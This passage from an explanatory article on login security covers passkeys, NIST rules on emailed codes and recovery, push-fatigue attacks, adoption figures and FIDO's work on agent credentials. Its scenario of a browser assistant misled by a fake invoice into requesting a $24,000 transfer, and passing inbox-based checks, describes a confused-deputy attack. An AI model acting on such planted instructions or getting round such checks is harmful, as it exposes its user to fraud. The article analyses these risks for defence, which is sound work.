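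Synced passkeys are stored in a cloud account. Someone who takes over that account may obtain the user's passkeys for many sites at once, so the account could also be a single point of identity compromise. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require the stored keys to have protection equivalent to two-factor login, and they warn that the cloud account's recovery process is a potential weakness.

### Emailed codes, approval prompts and deliberate acts

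An out-of-band check uses a second channel, such as a text message, to confirm that the person logging in controls a particular device. The guidelines don't allow email as that channel because an inbox may be protected by only a password, and someone could intercept or redirect the message in transit. An assistant with access to the inbox is another reason to avoid email, since it can read a code sent there.

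Recovery codes are exempt from this ban because Temoshok and colleagues don't count them as authentication. A service may therefore email one, valid for up to 24 hours, whereas a texted recovery code may last only ten minutes. What an emailed code can open depends on the account:

- If the service has never verified the owner's identity, one code is enough.
- If the account has two-factor login, recovery takes one code plus an authenticator that still works, or two codes of different kinds, or a repeat of the identity check.

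Emailed and texted codes count as the same kind, so having both isn't enough. But a password appears to count as a working authenticator, so an intruder who has stolen the architect's password and can read her inbox through her assistant could satisfy the rule for a two-factor account.

Services must let users register at least two electronic addresses, and must notify every address on file whenever an account is recovered. The second address helps if an assistant has access to the first, because the assistant might be able to delete the warning from an inbox it manages.

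The guidelines also no longer accept a common phone prompt that shows a number on each screen and asks the user to approve the login if they match. People tend to approve without comparing. In an "authentication fatigue" attack, the attacker sends request after request until the victim approves one to make them stop. The user must now transfer a secret from one screen to the other, for example by typing the number from the login page into her phone. If an attacker started the login, the number is on his screen, and she has nothing to type unless he calls, gives her the number and persuades her to enter it. Choosing from a short list of numbers doesn't satisfy the rule, because she might guess correctly.

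A related requirement is authentication intent, which means that the user must respond explicitly to each request. Pressing a button on a hardware key counts, but a face scan alone may not, because the phone's camera might capture her face while she is doing something else. The guidelines require intent at the highest level of assurance and recommend it at the middle one. This is meant to make it harder for malware or other software to use a key without its owner's knowledge. It also hinders an assistant, which can fill in a form but can't press a physical button. However, pressing a button to log in doesn't show that the user agreed to whatever happens afterwards.

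### A $24,000 transfer

Suppose the architect has logged in to her bank with a passkey, and her assistant is working in the same browser. It finds an invoice in her inbox and asks the bank to send $24,000 to an account she has never paid before. The session is valid whether the invoice is genuine or written by a thief, so the bank needs a further check.

| Check | Can the assistant pass it without her? | What a pass shows |
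|---|---|---|
| Personal question | Yes, if the answer is in its memory or her inbox | Somebody has the answer |
| Emailed code | Yes, if it can read her inbox | Somebody can read the inbox |
| Push approval | Not without her phone | Somebody tapped "approve" |
| Passkey confirmation showing payee and amount | Not without her fingerprint or PIN, if the key requires one | Somebody unlocked her key for this payment |

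If the assistant has the answer and can read the inbox, it passes the first two checks about as often as she does, so the bank learns almost nothing about which of them it is dealing with. Under NIST's guidelines, neither check counts as authentication.

A push approval is better because it involves a second device, but an attacker can time the prompt to arrive when the user expects one. The architect has just asked her assistant to deal with some invoices, so she expects a prompt from the bank. She may be more likely to approve a single prompt at that moment than any of fifty sent in the middle of the night.

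For the passkey confirmation, the bank can build the challenge from the payment itself:

$$c = H(\text{payee},\ \text{account number},\ \text{amount},\ r)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, as in AP2's signed mandates, and $r$ is a random number that makes each challenge new. If anyone changes the account number after she confirms, the hash no longer matches, so the bank can refuse the payment. European rules already require this kind of link, called dynamic linking, for many online payments.

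An ordinary passkey prompt shows the website but not the payee, so the bank has to display the payment details too. It should show them somewhere the assistant can't alter them, such as the bank's own app on her phone. With a web standard called Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser shows the payee and amount in its own window and includes them in what the key signs.

Even a perfect confirmation that the architect agreed to pay this account can't prove that the account belongs to the supplier. She may approve a false account if she is expecting a bill for about that amount. The bank can point out that she hasn't paid this account before, but for $24,000 she should also call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

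### How many logins use passkeys

Surveys show higher passkey use than login counts do. The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May that 5 billion passkeys were in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account, and 49% used passkeys regularly where they could. The Alliance promotes passkeys, and its online survey left out the people least likely to have a passkey.

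The FIDO Alliance's October 2025 index covers nine large companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Passkeys were available for 93% of accounts, but only 36% of accounts had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports similar figures from the password manager Dashlane for the year to June 2026. Passkeys accounted for 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. Dashlane's users logged in with passkeys nearly twice as often as a year earlier, but people who pay for a password manager probably care more about security than most.

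Many websites don't offer passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry's software looked for them on the 100,000 most popular sites and found them on 9,397, or about 12% of those it could reach. The share was 20% among the top 100. The software couldn't log in, so it missed some sites that offer passkeys only in their account settings.

Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to using passkeys. In a survey by the login companies Yubico and Okta, 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with passwords (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*).

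Adoption may rise as large services promote or require passkeys. *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the British government began offering them to the service's more than 23 million users in September 2026. LY Corporation is requiring Yahoo Japan's users to switch by spring 2027, but Muncaster reports that few companies force the change.

### Recovery and help desks

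Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often attackers get in through recovery or a help desk instead of the login page. Wang and colleagues measured how many sites leave the recovery route open, but not how often attackers use it. Temoshok and colleagues warn that attackers may deceive or bribe customer service staff, but they give no figures either.

In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, Clorox alleged that an intruder phoned a help desk run by its contractor Cognizant in 2023, and that staff reset passwords without checking who was calling. Cognizant denied that it was to blame. If Clorox's account is right, the intruder needed no personal facts, so an assistant's memory would not have helped. Stolen memories are most useful to an intruder when a help desk asks personal questions and accepts the answers as proof of identity.

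A help desk can avoid that by sending a code to a device the customer has already registered or by repeating the original identity check. Recognising her voice is not a good substitute, and the guidelines bar services from using voice comparison for authentication.

Passkeys may make careful account recovery more practical, because when fewer customers are locked out, staff should have more time to check each one. Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025) reports that companies in the FIDO index had up to 81% fewer login-related help-desk incidents, though that figure is the best result, not the average.

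### What stronger checks cost

Some people don't have a suitable device of their own, and some families share phones, so the guidelines advise public services to let several people register the same one. Services must also offer alternatives to fingerprints and face scans, and to texted codes for people with poor phone coverage. These exceptions are fair to customers, but each can give attackers another way into an account.

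A synced passkey survives the loss of a phone but depends on the security of the cloud account. A hardware key that nobody can copy is safer from thieves, but its owner can't restore it if she loses it. Temoshok and colleagues advise services to encourage at least two separate means of login, which for the architect might mean a second hardware key in a drawer at home. She would have to buy the second key and register both before losing either.

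Logging in with a passkey is usually easier than typing a password, and Expert Insights reports that it takes 73% less time. Most of the extra friction comes from confirming payments and from slower recovery. McConvey (2026) reports in *Elevated fraud risk brings friction back into fashion for European bank customers* that European consumers are increasingly willing to accept stricter checks that are clearly meant to prevent fraud. A bank would still do better to ask for confirmation only for new payees and unusually large amounts, so that customers keep reading the requests.

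### Separate credentials for assistants

All these checks are meant to confirm that the customer is present. Another approach is to give the assistant its own credential, so the bank can tell when it is dealing with software. The FIDO Alliance points out that, under current systems, users may have to share their own credentials with an agent, and services have no reliable common way to verify who authorised an action and with what limits.

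On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance announced two working groups on AI agents, one for authentication and one for payments (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). The authentication group's tasks include setting clear boundaries between actions started by a user and those started by an agent (FIDO Alliance, *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*). Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* adds that services should be able to confirm that an agent is acting for a specific user within defined limits. OpenAI has joined the Alliance's board, which makes it more likely that a major assistant will support the resulting standards.

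The standards are still in development, but at the architect's bank such a system might work like this:

1. Her assistant's software creates its own key pair and sends the public key to the bank.
2. The bank asks the architect what the assistant may do. She allows it to read balances and pay existing payees up to $500 a month, and confirms this with her passkey.
3. The assistant signs each request with its own key.
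4. The bank carries out requests within the limits and records that the assistant made them.
5. If the assistant asks for anything more, such as the $24,000 transfer, the bank asks the architect to confirm it with her passkey.

OAuth tokens already do part of this, and a common standard could extend it to assistants that operate websites through a browser. The architect could also cancel the assistant's access without changing her own login. A thief who stole the assistant's key could spend at most $500 a month, and only by paying people the architect already pays.

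A separate credential doesn't solve the confused-deputy problem, because a misled assistant's requests still carry a valid signature. The protection comes from the limits and from requiring the architect to confirm anything beyond them. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says fraud teams and regulators need to establish afterwards what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A credential helps establish what the agent was allowed to do and whether it stayed within bounds, but establishing what the user authorised depends on how clearly the bank explained the limits when she approved them.

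The approach also depends on assistants using the credentials they are given. A company that can recognise an assistant can also refuse to serve it, and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity suggests that some would. If the architect's bank refused, she might let the assistant use her own login instead, and the bank again couldn't tell her from the assistant.
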